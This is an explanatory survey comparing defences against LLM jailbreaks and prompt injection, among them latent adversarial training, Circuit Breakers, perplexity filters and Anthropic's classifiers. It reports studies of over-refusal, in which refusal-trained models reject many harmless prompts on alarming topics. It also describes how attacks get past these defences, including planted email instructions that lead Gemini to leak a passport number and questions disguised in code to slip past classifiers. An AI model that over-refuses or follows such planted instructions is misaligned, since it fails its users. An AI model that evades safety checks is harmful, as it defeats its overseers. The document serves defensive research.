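GCG is slow because it has to choose among whole tokens. Activations are continuous numbers, so gradient descent can find a harmful change to them in far fewer steps. Latent adversarial training uses such changes in place of suffixes. In the version by Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, the simulated attacker looks for a small change $\delta$ to the activations $f_\theta(x)$ that makes a harmful answer $\tilde{y}$ likely, and the model then learns to give the safe answer $y$ despite that change:

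$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\, \tilde{y}\big), \qquad \min_\theta\; \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta^*),\, y\big)$$

Here $g_\theta$ is the part of the model that turns activations into an answer. Sheshadri and colleagues attacked four layers at once, together with the token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. They compared the result with plain refusal training, which used the "toward" and "away" losses but no attacker:

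| Llama-3-8B | Original | Refusal training | With latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG success | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| PAIR success | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling success | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Compliance with harmless requests | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

Most of the improvement against GCG came from plain refusal training. The latent attacks mattered more against PAIR, to which plain training had made the model more vulnerable. They lowered the MMLU score by about 2.5 points. The method needed nine times as much computation as plain refusal training, whereas R2D2 needed about 6,600 times as much.

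Training reduced compliance with harmless requests only slightly, but the test was easy because GPT-4 wrote those requests to match the harmful ones in style, and the original model complied with all of them. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their automatic grader may overstate the attack success rates. They also manually found ordinary-language prompts that still jailbroke the model after training.

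### Circuit Breakers

The methods above train the model to say no. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, instead disrupt the activations that the model needs to write harmful text. Their training uses a frozen copy of the original model. On harmful text $x_s$, it pushes the new model's activations away from the copy's, and on ordinary text $x_r$ it keeps the two close:

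$$\mathcal{L}_s = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(\mathrm{rep}_{\text{orig}}(x_s),\, \mathrm{rep}_{\text{new}}(x_s))\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_r = \big\|\mathrm{rep}_{\text{orig}}(x_r) - \mathrm{rep}_{\text{new}}(x_r)\big\|_2$$

The cosine is 1 when two activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The ReLU function replaces negative values with zero, so the training stops pushing the activations apart once they reach a right angle. The weight on $\mathcal{L}_s$ starts high and declines during training, while the weight on $\mathcal{L}_r$ rises. Some of the harmful training texts contain the answer without the request. The model thus learns to stop giving a harmful answer when it is in the state that a successful jailbreak would produce, whatever the prompt. It may then refuse or produce incoherent text.

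On Llama-3-8B, GCG's success rate dropped from 44.5% to 2.5%. For Mistral-7B, Zou and colleagues also included the R2D2 model:

| | Original Mistral chat model | R2D2 | Circuit Breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| AutoDAN (genetic version) | 93.4% | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% |
| MT-Bench score | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 |

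R2D2 did best against GCG, the attack it was trained on, and clearly worse against the others. It also complied with plain harmful requests about twice as often as with the same kind of request followed by a GCG suffix. It may have learned to treat gibberish as a reason to refuse, which is close to what a perplexity filter does. R2D2's MT-Bench score is further below the Mistral chat model's here than in Mazeika and colleagues' own comparison, because the Mistral model scores 7.60 here instead of 6.5.

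Circuit Breakers had almost no effect on these ability scores but increased false refusals, which a benchmark of exam questions would not detect. On prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3 and from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral.

Later attacks on Circuit Breakers did much better than those in the original tests. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reached a 100% success rate by optimising the input embeddings, where Zou and colleagues had reported 9.6% and 15.7% on their two models. Such embeddings need not correspond to any text that a user could type, so this result matters mainly when attackers have the weights, in which case they could also remove the protection by fine-tuning. Nasr and colleagues have since used reinforcement learning to find typed prompts that defeat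 Circuit Breakers too.

### Reasoning about a written policy

Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers can train that reasoning too. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in December 2024. They give a model a safety policy along with a request and let it reason about how the policy applies. A judge model that also has the policy selects good examples. They then delete the policy from the prompt and fine-tune the model on what remains, so that it learns to recall the relevant rules by itself. Fine-tuning minimises $-\log \pi_\theta(c, y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the request without the policy, $c$ is the reasoning and $y$ is the answer. In a further round of reinforcement learning, the judge model scores the answers against the policy.

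Deliberative alignment may plausibly make suffixes less effective. GCG optimises a suffix to produce the first words of the answer, but a reasoning model may write hundreds of tokens before those words, and at any point it can identify the request as breaking a rule. A suffix would therefore have to steer the whole chain of reasoning. However, an attacker can try to influence the reasoning too, and *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in models trained this way to the base model. The method also uses more compute, because the model has to generate the reasoning before it can answer, even for harmless requests.

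In 2026, Hofer and colleagues measured transfer rates below 2% for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is consistent with better refusal training. However, the suffixes came from a small Qwen model with very different weights, which could also explain the low rates. A search that used the weights of GPT-5 or Claude might succeed far more often, but only the companies that have those weights can run one.

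### Harmless requests on alarming topics

Researchers measure over-refusal with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, usually from XSTest or the much larger OR-Bench. One XSTest prompt is a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. A thief would use nearly the same words, except for the stated purpose.

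XSTest cannot show how much Circuit Breakers increases refusals of harmless prompts, because Zou and colleagues included it in their training data as text on which the model should not change. Chen, Wang and colleagues published a direct comparison using OR-Bench in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (October 2026). They trained three open models with five latent methods and attacked them with GCG. The first number in each cell is the average harmfulness score, from 0 to 100, that an automatic grader gave the answers. The second is the share of harmless OR-Bench prompts that the model refused.

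| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.9 / 5.6% | 29.8 / 10.0% | 63.3 / 1.2% |
| Targeted latent training | 6.9 / 21.5% | 4.5 / 38.4% | 9.7 / 4.7% |
| ReFAT | 6.2 / 16.7% | 5.7 / 29.9% | 8.9 / 3.6% |
| Deep-Refusal | 5.0 / 18.1% | 4.0 / 32.3% | 8.2 / 3.9% |
| DAT | 4.0 / 15.4% | 3.3 / 27.4% | 7.9 / 3.3% |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 1.3 / 12.5% | 2.2 / 19.5% | 3.2 / 4.2% |

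Sheshadri and colleagues proposed targeted latent training. ReFAT and Deep-Refusal remove the refusal direction during training so that the model learns to refuse without it. DAT trains the model against a wider range of generated attack prompts.

Chen and colleagues' own method tries to cover many kinds of harmful behaviour at once. It learns a set of directions to add to the activations at an early layer. For each direction $v_k$, let $c_k$ be the average change it causes at a later layer across a batch of harmful prompts. With these averages as the columns of a matrix $\mathbf{C}$, the method maximises the nuclear norm $\|\mathbf{C}\|_*$, the sum of the matrix's singular values. This norm is large when each direction has a strong, consistent effect and the effects differ from one another, because

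$$\|\mathbf{C}\|_* \le \sum_{k} \|c_k\|_2$$

with equality only when the columns are all at right angles. The model then learns to refuse harmful requests under every direction and to keep its usual answers to harmless ones. In a test on Qwen, 64 dissimilar directions protected the model as well as the full set of 512, so variety mattered more than number.

All five methods made all three models refuse more harmless prompts. Llama 3's refusal rate on these prompts rose from one in ten to between two and nearly four in ten. But the increase depended on the method, and the one with the lowest GCG scores also had the fewest false refusals on two of the three models. The OR-Bench figures may be too favourable because the training data included 1,000 other prompts from the same benchmark. The results are also limited to standard attacks and to models far smaller than those that large companies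 deploy.

General ability declined less, with average accuracy on three academic tests falling by 0.8 to 5.4 points. Targeted latent training lowered Llama 3's average by only two points but nearly quadrupled its false refusals. Developers who check only academic benchmarks would therefore miss most of the damage.

These rates are not comparable with a filter's false-positive rate on ordinary prompts, because every OR-Bench prompt is borderline. If 1% of a service's benign prompts are of this kind and the model refuses 38% of them, it refuses about 0.4% of all benign prompts for this reason. Jain and colleagues' windowed filter, by comparison, flagged 8.9% of ordinary instructions. But the model's refusals are concentrated among particular groups, such as nurses who ask about overdoses, security researchers, or novelists who write about crime.

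A perplexity filter would let nearly all of their questions through, since they are fluent sentences. The harmless prompts it blocks mostly contain code, misspellings, rare names or less common languages. Detectors that use a model's activations can make the same mistakes as a model trained to refuse, because they rely on similar signals of harm. Zhang and colleagues report that many of these detectors flag harmless prompts that sound alarming, although their own flagged only 2% of such prompts on Llama 2.

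Few benign prompts both contain unusual text and sound harmful, so a perplexity filter and a refusal-trained model mostly reject different ones by mistake. If each wrongly rejected a different 1% of benign prompts, a service using both would reject 2% of them. An operator can quickly loosen the filter by raising its threshold, but reducing over-refusal usually requires retraining the model.

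## Filters and refusal training under the same attacks

Few studies have tested a perplexity filter and a refusal-trained model against the same attacks. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) comes closest. In its tests on two older open models, replacing a weakly trained model with one that refuses more readily cut the success rate of a fluent attack from 74% to 15%, while adding a perplexity filter made almost no difference. The replacement model also refused half of the harmless requests. Two other studies cover more defences and newer models, but each leaves out part of the comparison.

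### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Nasr and colleagues released *The Attacker Moves Second* in October 2025 and presented it at USENIX Security in 2026. They used four kinds of attacker: a gradient search, a language model trained with reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search in which a language model proposes the changes, and people. More than 500 people competed online for $20,000 in prizes. For each of 12 defences, the researchers chose the attackers they thought most likely to succeed.

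Three of the defences train the model itself. Nasr and colleagues got harmful answers in 100% of cases from a model trained with Circuit Breakers, which disrupts the activations behind harmful text. StruQ and MetaSecAlign, which train a model to ignore instructions planted in the material it reads, failed in 100% and 96% of cases respectively. Four other defences are filters. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the protected model, Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor failed in 90% to 94% of cases, and PIGuard in 71%. The remaining five defences, which rely on special instructions or hidden test strings, all failed more often than PIGuard.

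PIGuard and Circuit Breakers faced different kinds of attack, so their results don't show that PIGuard is stronger. Circuit Breakers was tested on jailbreaks, in which the user asks for something harmful. The filters, including PIGuard, were tested on prompt injections. A planted instruction to email a colleague is not harmful in itself, so a filter has little to detect. Nasr and colleagues kept each defence's original type of test and warn against comparing success rates across defences.

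Three of the four filters are small text classifiers trained on benign and malicious prompts, and the fourth, Model Armor, is proprietary. None was a perplexity filter, so the results don't directly measure how well token statistics detect attacks. They also don't cover all refusal training. Nasr and colleagues argue that adversarial training gives real robustness only when it optimises new attacks during training. R2D2 and latent adversarial training do this, but neither was among the 12 defences tested.

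### Filters and training against prompt injection

One part of the study allows a comparison between filters and training. The researchers ran the same adaptive evolutionary search against several combinations of model and filter on AgentDojo, where an assistant does office tasks and some of the material it reads contains planted instructions. MetaSecAlign is Llama 3.3 70B with extra training, so the two models can be compared with and without each filter. Each table cell gives the share of ordinary tasks completed, then the success rates of a fixed attack and of the adaptive search.

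| Filter | Llama 3.3 70B | MetaSecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% / 35% / 100% | 73% / 5% / 96% |
| Protect AI | 29% / 31% / 94% | 34% / 6% / 94% |
| PIGuard | 31% / 1% / 61% | 38% / 0% / 64% |
| PromptGuard | 58% / 35% / 99% | 68% / 4% / 95% |
| Model Armor | 51% / 33% / 82% | 58% / 4% / 82% |

The training and PIGuard both look excellent against the fixed attack. The training hardly helped against the adaptive search, while PIGuard still stopped more than a third of the attacks. But PIGuard also cut the share of tasks completed from 57% to 31%, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that its advantage would hold at a practical false-positive rate.

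Combining PIGuard with the trained model was no safer than using PIGuard alone, since the attacks covered only 80 scenarios and the difference between 61% and 64% means little. The combination did slow the attacker down. The median successful search took 14 queries with no defence, 45 against PIGuard on the ordinary Llama model, and 93 against the combination, which is still few for an automated attack.

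Attack success also depended on the protected model. Attacks on GPT-5 Mini with no filter succeeded in 75% of cases, a lower rate than for Gemini 2.5 Pro behind three of the four filters. Nasr and colleagues stopped each search at 800 queries and expect that a higher limit would raise the figure for GPT-5 Mini.

People did better than the search. In 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one participant succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. This compares a group of people with a single run of a program, but the best individual who tried all 29 also beat the search, with 75%.

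The competition's success rates per submission are much less informative. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it, but a filter that only blocks text shouldn't make the remaining attacks more effective. The prizes rewarded the shortest successful prompt, so participants had a reason to resubmit trimmed versions of attacks that already worked, which may explain much of the difference.

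### Six input-side defences against public jailbreaks

In a 2026 audit, Pratap and colleagues tested newer models and included a perplexity detector. They ran 100 semantic jailbreaks on six open models, with no defence and with five defences that act on the prompt. They tested a sixth defence, which monitors whole conversations, using attacks that spread a request over four turns. The table gives attack success rates for some of these conditions.

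| Model | No defence | Perplexity detector | SmoothLLM | Four-turn attacks with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 5% | 0% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0% | 1.2% | 4% | 75.7% |
| Phi-4 14B | 24% | 11% | 38% | 56.1% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56% | 52% | 49% | 59.9% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.9% |
| Mean | 13.3% | 11.5% | 15.2% | 42.1% |

None of the other single-turn defences changed the mean by more than three percentage points. The rates for individual models changed much more, sometimes for the worse. Self-Denoised Smoothing, which masks words and has the model fill them in again, halved Granite's rate to 28% but raised Phi-4's to 36%.

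In the perplexity column, the mean success rate fell from 13.3% to 11.5% even though the detector never fired in 3,000 records. If a detector flags nothing, the model receives the same prompts as before and the rate should stay the same. Blocking also cannot explain why Gemma's rate rose from 0% to 5%.

The counts suggest that the answers or their grades varied between runs. Pratap and colleagues scored each prompt at five thresholds, which gives 500 records per model. DeepSeek's 1.2% is therefore six successes, but the number would be a multiple of five if each prompt had one answer and one grade and the detector never intervened. The paper also says that a token-ratio heuristic "filtered" another 803 records, although no score crossed the threshold. If that means the system blocked those prompts, then the defence did intervene. If not, the fall to 11.5% is probably noise. Either way, the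 fall is not evidence that perplexity filtering works on semantic jailbreaks.

The detector that Pratap and colleagues audited also differs from the Alon and Kamfonas filter it is meant to represent. Alon and Kamfonas's best perplexity threshold was about 1,000. Pratap and colleagues used a token ratio over 10-token windows, with thresholds from 2 to 10, which cannot be raw perplexities because almost any ordinary prompt would exceed 10. The audit is therefore weak evidence about the original filter's exact miss rate, though that filter also missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks in Alon and Kamfonas's test.

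### Does the choice of model matter more than the defence?

Pratap and colleagues conclude that, for single-turn attacks, choosing a well-aligned model matters more than choosing a defence. This held in their test, where Granite with its best defence still complied with 28% of the jailbreaks, while none of the four resistant models complied with more than 11% under any single-turn defence.

However, the five single-turn defences were a poor basis for judging defences in general. Most were built for attacks with fragile or unusual text, and the audit deliberately left out filters that check the model's answers. Llama Guard 3, which graded the answers, would have blocked nearly every answer counted as a success if it had been used as an output filter with the same instructions. That is circular as a measure of Llama Guard's quality, but it shows how much the conclusion depends on which defences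 the researchers included.

The prompts came from public sources, so developers may have trained the resistant models on some of them. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that all ten guard models he tested did worse on new prompts than on public ones. The accuracy of Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 91.0% to 33.8%. Chat models may not behave the same way, but a score of 0 out of 100 on public jailbreaks doesn't show that a model would refuse new ones.

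The attackers in the audit also did not know about the defences or adapt to them. This makes the defences' failure more serious, and it means the success of the four models is weaker evidence that they are robust.

The claim doesn't hold when an attack spans several turns. DeepSeek went from refusing everything to 75.7% compliance, the worst result of the six models, and only OLMo's compliance rate stayed low. Pratap and colleagues acknowledge this exception. They ran no multi-turn test without the monitor, so we can't tell from these figures whether it helped. We can tell that a model's refusals on one type of attack are weak evidence of how it will respond to another, and the same is true of filters.

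### A perplexity filter and a stronger model under one attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed let the attacker adapt to each defence. They tested 100 harmful requests on two seven-billion-parameter models: Vicuna, which has little safety training, and Llama-2-Chat, which has much more. Their perplexity filter scored 16-token windows, with a threshold that blocked 1% of 805 ordinary instructions. The main attack surrounded each request with fluent sentences, and they ran it three times.

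| | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, no filter | 74% | 15% |
| Attack success, perplexity filter | 72% | 18% |
| Attack success, guard model | 3% | 1% |
| Harmless requests refused, no filter | 8% | 50% |
| Harmless OR-Bench requests refused, no filter | 16% | 88% |

The filter let through all 100 fluent prompts in one full set. Searches against a defence started from the prompts that the undefended search had found, so they had more time to improve those prompts. The 18% on Llama 2 therefore doesn't mean that the filter helped the attacker.

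With a fixed gibberish suffix, the result was the opposite. The suffix raised the success rate on Vicuna from 7% to 32%, and the filter blocked every prompt that contained it while adding no refusals on the harmless requests in the table. Those requests were fluent English sentences, an easy test for a perplexity filter, but an operator worried only about copied gibberish suffixes would get this protection with little downside.

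Llama 2's refusal training reduced the success of the fluent attack by about 60 percentage points, but it also made the model refuse a great many harmless requests. The 15% underestimates what an attacker could achieve, because prompts optimised against a different defence worked on the undefended Llama 2 for 42% of requests. Both models date from 2023, and newer training methods can add more robustness for each additional false refusal.

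In the table, the guard model looks far better than either approach, but its advantage depended on the attack. A second attacker, a language model that rewrote the request after each failure, used about a thirtieth as many attempts as the first. It succeeded on 22% of requests to Vicuna with no defence, 24% with the perplexity filter and 19% with the guard. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that the attacker failed on four-fifths of requests with the guard in place, but it also failed on 78% with no defence.

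Tests of a perplexity filter need an undefended baseline, because the filter could otherwise get credit for semantic jailbreaks that a well-trained model behind it refused. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) separated a guard's refusals from those of the model behind it. When an attack disguised the request as code or formal logic, the guard blocked 28 to 30 of 100 prompts, and the model itself refused another 34 to 44. When the request was in an image, the text-only guard blocked nothing, yet one system still refused 91 of 100. The guard's share of refusals reached 99% only when the test gave it the undisguised request, which a deployed guard would never receive.

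### The two approaches side by side

No single experiment covers every row of this comparison, so the ranges combine tests with different models and attackers.

| | Perplexity filter | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish suffixes, attacker not adapting | Catches nearly all | Stronger methods leave GCG a 1% to 19% success rate on small models |
| Fluent suffixes | Misses most | Often resists them, even after training on gibberish alone |
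| Semantic jailbreaks | Misses nearly all | Varies widely between models and methods |
| Adaptive attacker | Token-swapping attacks keep most of their success at permissive thresholds | Circuit Breakers failed in 100% of cases |
| Harmless prompts it rejects | Code, rare names, less common languages | Questions about alarming subjects |
| Computing cost | A little for every prompt | Hours to days of GPU time once, then usually nothing per prompt |
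| Updating | Change the threshold | Retrain the model and test it again |
| Access needed | The prompt and a small scoring model | The model's weights |

Which approach uses less computing power depends on traffic. If a filter used 10 milliseconds of GPU time per prompt, it would use as much as R2D2's training (128 GPU-hours) after about 46 million prompts. A small service might never receive that many, but a large one could within days. Larger models would take more computing power to train, while the same small filter could still score their prompts.

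Guard models use more compute per prompt than a perplexity filter, and the amount varies greatly. Xin and colleagues found that Llama Guard took 0.028 seconds to check a prompt and its answer, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 took 7.22 seconds and cost about one cent. (The paper's text gives these times in milliseconds, but its table gives seconds, which is far more plausible for o3.) Llama Guard wrongly flagged 6% of harmless prompts about the same topics as harmful ones, and o3 wrongly flagged 14%.

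A perplexity filter is easy to update mainly because it has so little to change, and no new threshold will make it detect semantic jailbreaks. Retraining a model can address new attacks of any kind, but *GUARD-SLM* (2026) notes that training-level defences may need costly human annotation and expensive retraining. Developers also have to check that the retrained model still does everything else well.

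A guard model is easier to retrain than the main model because a mistake in it affects only what the system blocks. *DARWIN* (2026) observes that guards usually stay fixed after deployment, and describes one that keeps training on new attacks from an evolving attacker. The guard's average detection rate on nine benchmarks was 95.0%. This shows that regular updates are feasible, but benchmark prompts don't adapt to the guard as an attacker would.

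### Why two layers rarely multiply their protection

Suppose a filter misses 10% of attacks and the model answers 20% of all attacks. Together they let through 10% × 20% = 2% only if their failures are independent, meaning that the model also answers 20% of the attacks the filter misses.

For two defences that see the same prompts, with failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and a correlation $\rho$ between their failures, the share of attacks that beats both is

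$$J = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

With the rates in the example, this becomes $J = 0.02 + 0.12\rho$. A correlation of one third raises $J$ from 2% to 6%. $J$ reaches its maximum of 10% when the model answers every attack that the filter misses.

A mixture of attack types is enough to create such a correlation. If 900 of 1,000 attacks contain gibberish and 100 are fluent, a filter that catches all the gibberish prompts and none of the fluent ones has a miss rate of 10%. Suppose the model would answer 140 of the gibberish prompts and 60 of the fluent ones, which is 20% overall. The filter misses all 60 of those fluent prompts, so the true rate of attacks that get through both layers is 6%.

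An adaptive attacker makes this much worse by changing the mixture of attacks. Once they notice that gibberish never works, they make every attempt fluent. The filter then misses 100% of attacks instead of 10%, and the success rate rises to 60%, even though neither defence has changed. The 10% miss rate applied only to the earlier mixture.

Measurements of the guard model in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study show the same effect. The guard missed 4% of the fluent prompts from the first attack, and the second attack succeeded on 22% of requests without a guard. Multiplying those rates predicts a success rate of about 1% with the guard in place. The measured rate was 19% when the second attacker could adapt to the guard.

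Even if the chance of beating both layers really were 2% per attempt, an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would have about a 64% chance ($1 - 0.98^{50}$) of succeeding at least once.

Some requests are also easier to get answered than others. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that this explained 71% of the correlation between the failures of six defences on Vicuna, not counting the guard. They had expected the defences to fail together because they all protect the same model, but could not distinguish any such effect from the correlation between two runs of the same attack with no defence.

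Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked several defences at once. A stack of six, including the perplexity filter but not the guard, failed on 57% of requests, compared with 65% for its best member alone. When the six were attacked separately, all of them failed on the same 47% of requests, which was the predicted failure rate for the stack. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between 47% and 57% to interactions between the defences, but much of it is probably due to chance differences between attack runs. If two runs against the undefended model each succeeded on 74% of requests, with the measured correlation, both would succeed on only about 67%. Requiring success in six separate runs therefore underestimates the stack's failure rate, even if the defences don't interact.

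Adding layers also increased false refusals by more than the separate tests suggested. The six defences and the guard together refused 83% of a set of 100 harmless requests, although only 60% had been refused by at least one of them when each was tested alone. The perplexity filter added no refusals on that set. To find out how safe or usable a combination is, an operator has to test the whole system, both against attackers who can adapt to all of it and on harmless prompts like those its users send.

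## What deployed systems and recorded attacks show

Google and Anthropic have described in detail how they defend commercial models. When Google tested a perplexity filter, it caught most attacks that contained random tokens but none written in ordinary language. Anthropic uses classifiers that assess text by its meaning, and the latest version refuses about one request in 2,000. In most of the prompts recovered from attackers' machines in 2026, the attacker simply claimed to have permission, which a perplexity filter would probably not flag.

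### Google's perplexity test on Gemini

The attacks in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* hide instructions in an email or a calendar event that the user asks Gemini to summarise. The instructions tell Gemini to send the attacker the user's passport number. Google's researchers generated the instructions in three ways. Beam Search appends random tokens to a plain instruction and keeps those that make the leak more likely. It resembles GCG but needs only output probabilities. The researchers dropped GCG after early trials because Beam Search was more efficient. Actor Critic and TAP use a language model to rewrite the instruction, so the result reads normally.

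At a 1% false-positive rate, the filter detected 75% of Beam Search attacks on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 68.75% on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. It detected none of the Actor Critic or TAP attacks on either model. The test may have been small, since 68.75% is exactly 11 out of 16.

Even detecting 75% of attacks gives little protection when attackers can choose which string to send. For Gemini 2.0, the researchers reported the success rate of the best string from each method. The table covers the calendar test, and its last column shows results for Gemini 2.5 without a filter, after Google had trained it on such attacks.

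| Attack | Gemini 2.0, no filter | Gemini 2.0, filter, fixed attack | Gemini 2.0, filter, adapted attack | Gemini 2.5, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search | 98.6% | 97.8% | 68.0% | 0% |
| Actor Critic | 96.8% | 65.4% | 75.0% | 59.6% |
| TAP | 100% | 99.8% | 62.4% | 94.6% |

The best Beam Search string worked almost as well with the filter as without it. If a filter catches 15 of 20 strings, the attacker can send one of the other five. Two of the attacks became weaker when adapted to the filter, perhaps because the filter gave the search an erratic target. That doesn't help the defender, because the fixed strings still worked.

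For Gemini 2.5, the researchers collected thousands of successful attacks and trained the model to carry out the user's real request instead of the attacker's. Beam Search, the only kind of attack that the perplexity filter could detect, then failed completely in the calendar test, although the training had not included the calendar tool. Its success rate in the email test fell from 74.8% to 4.2%. The training did much less against TAP. Gemini 2.5 also differs from Gemini 2.0 in other ways, so the training may not explain the whole change.

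Another defence did much better than the perplexity filter on Gemini 2.0. A separate model received the user's request and Gemini's proposed action, but not the email or event, and judged whether the action made sense. The best fixed attack succeeded 0.4% of the time, and the best adapted attack 3%. The defence works when the user asks for a summary and Gemini tries to send a passport number. It could fail if the user asked Gemini to forward some emails and the attacker changed only the recipient.

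The researchers' caution about code, links and mathematics matters more for an assistant that handles all three than for one that only reads emails. They set the filter's threshold using benign emails, so their false-positive rates don't measure how often the filter would flag technical documents.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's best-documented defence against jailbreaks classifies conversations by their subject. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two language models that guard a chat model, one checking the prompt and the other the answer. They are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a dangerous field, such as chemical or biological weapons.

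The classifiers learn from a "constitution" that lists permitted subjects, such as high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as obtaining restricted chemicals. A model without safety training writes example prompts and answers for each category. Anthropic then expands the set by translating and rewording the examples and adding known jailbreaks. To cover a new danger, it can change the constitution and retrain the classifiers.

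After every token, the output classifier estimates whether the full answer will be harmful and stops the answer if the score gets too high. Sharma and colleagues list GCG among the attacks this mitigates. Even if a suffix makes the model agree to a request, the harmful content still has to appear in the answer, which the classifier checks.

In the main test, about 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model gave. One apparent success came from a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. The system refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, which made it far too strict for normal use.

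Sharma and colleagues also measured what each layer contributed, using a random sample of the participants' prompts:

| System | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | about 16% |
| Safety-trained model | about 14% |
| Safety-trained model with input classifier | 2% |
| Safety-trained model with both classifiers | 0.5% |

The classifiers reduced jailbreak success far more than safety training did. But the participants often disguised their questions to get past the classifiers, so the sample probably contained few of the plain requests that refusal training handles best.

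A more practical version, which covered only chemical weapons, blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the safety-trained model alone. It used 23.7% more computation and raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. Refusals rose more for questions about chemistry.

### The later version

Further testing revealed two weaknesses. An attacker could scatter a question through a computer program and have the model reassemble it, or have the model answer in code words that made sense only to someone who had seen the prompt. Such disguises also make the model less capable. One cut Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49%, and another cut it to 32.3%.

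Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the prompt. To reduce the cost, they then put a linear probe in front of it. The probe computes a weighted sum of the activations $\psi_t$ that the chat model has already produced at each token. During training, it averages this score over the latest $M = 16$ tokens:

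$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}\left(W^{\mathsf T}\psi_{t-k} + b\right)$$

$W$ and $b$ are learned weights. The formula has the same form as windowed perplexity, but it averages a learned estimate of harm instead of surprisal. In use, a running average replaces the fixed window. If the probe's score is high enough, the exchange classifier checks the conversation, and the final score combines the two:

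$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token for a 27-billion-parameter chat model, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. A company that runs its own model can therefore check for harmful meaning with almost no extra computation, which removes much of the perplexity filter's efficiency advantage. Activation detectors did badly against attackers who had the model's weights, but customers of a closed model don't have them.

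| System | Relative computing cost | Serious flaws found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

A serious flaw here is an attack that got the system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in enough detail. The final system had the lowest rate of serious flaws, but too few were found to prove that it is the most secure. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 flaws on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The improvement in cost is much clearer.

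Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. Experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the system with two classifiers in sequence, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so the false-positive rate is at most 0.05%. That is far below the rate for Jain and colleagues' windowed filter. The classifiers' task is easier in one respect, because few users ask about anything close to chemical or biological weapons.

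A classifier also protects only the traffic it checks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that between May 2025 and April 2026 Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on its human-feedback platforms, which about 50,000 people had access to.

### Why review tolerates more errors than blocking

The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the exchange classifier, roughly 110 exchanges for each one the system refuses. Blocking all of them would make the service very frustrating to use. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the first stage can raise many false alarms because it doesn't refuse anything. A false alarm there uses some computation, but the user never notices it.

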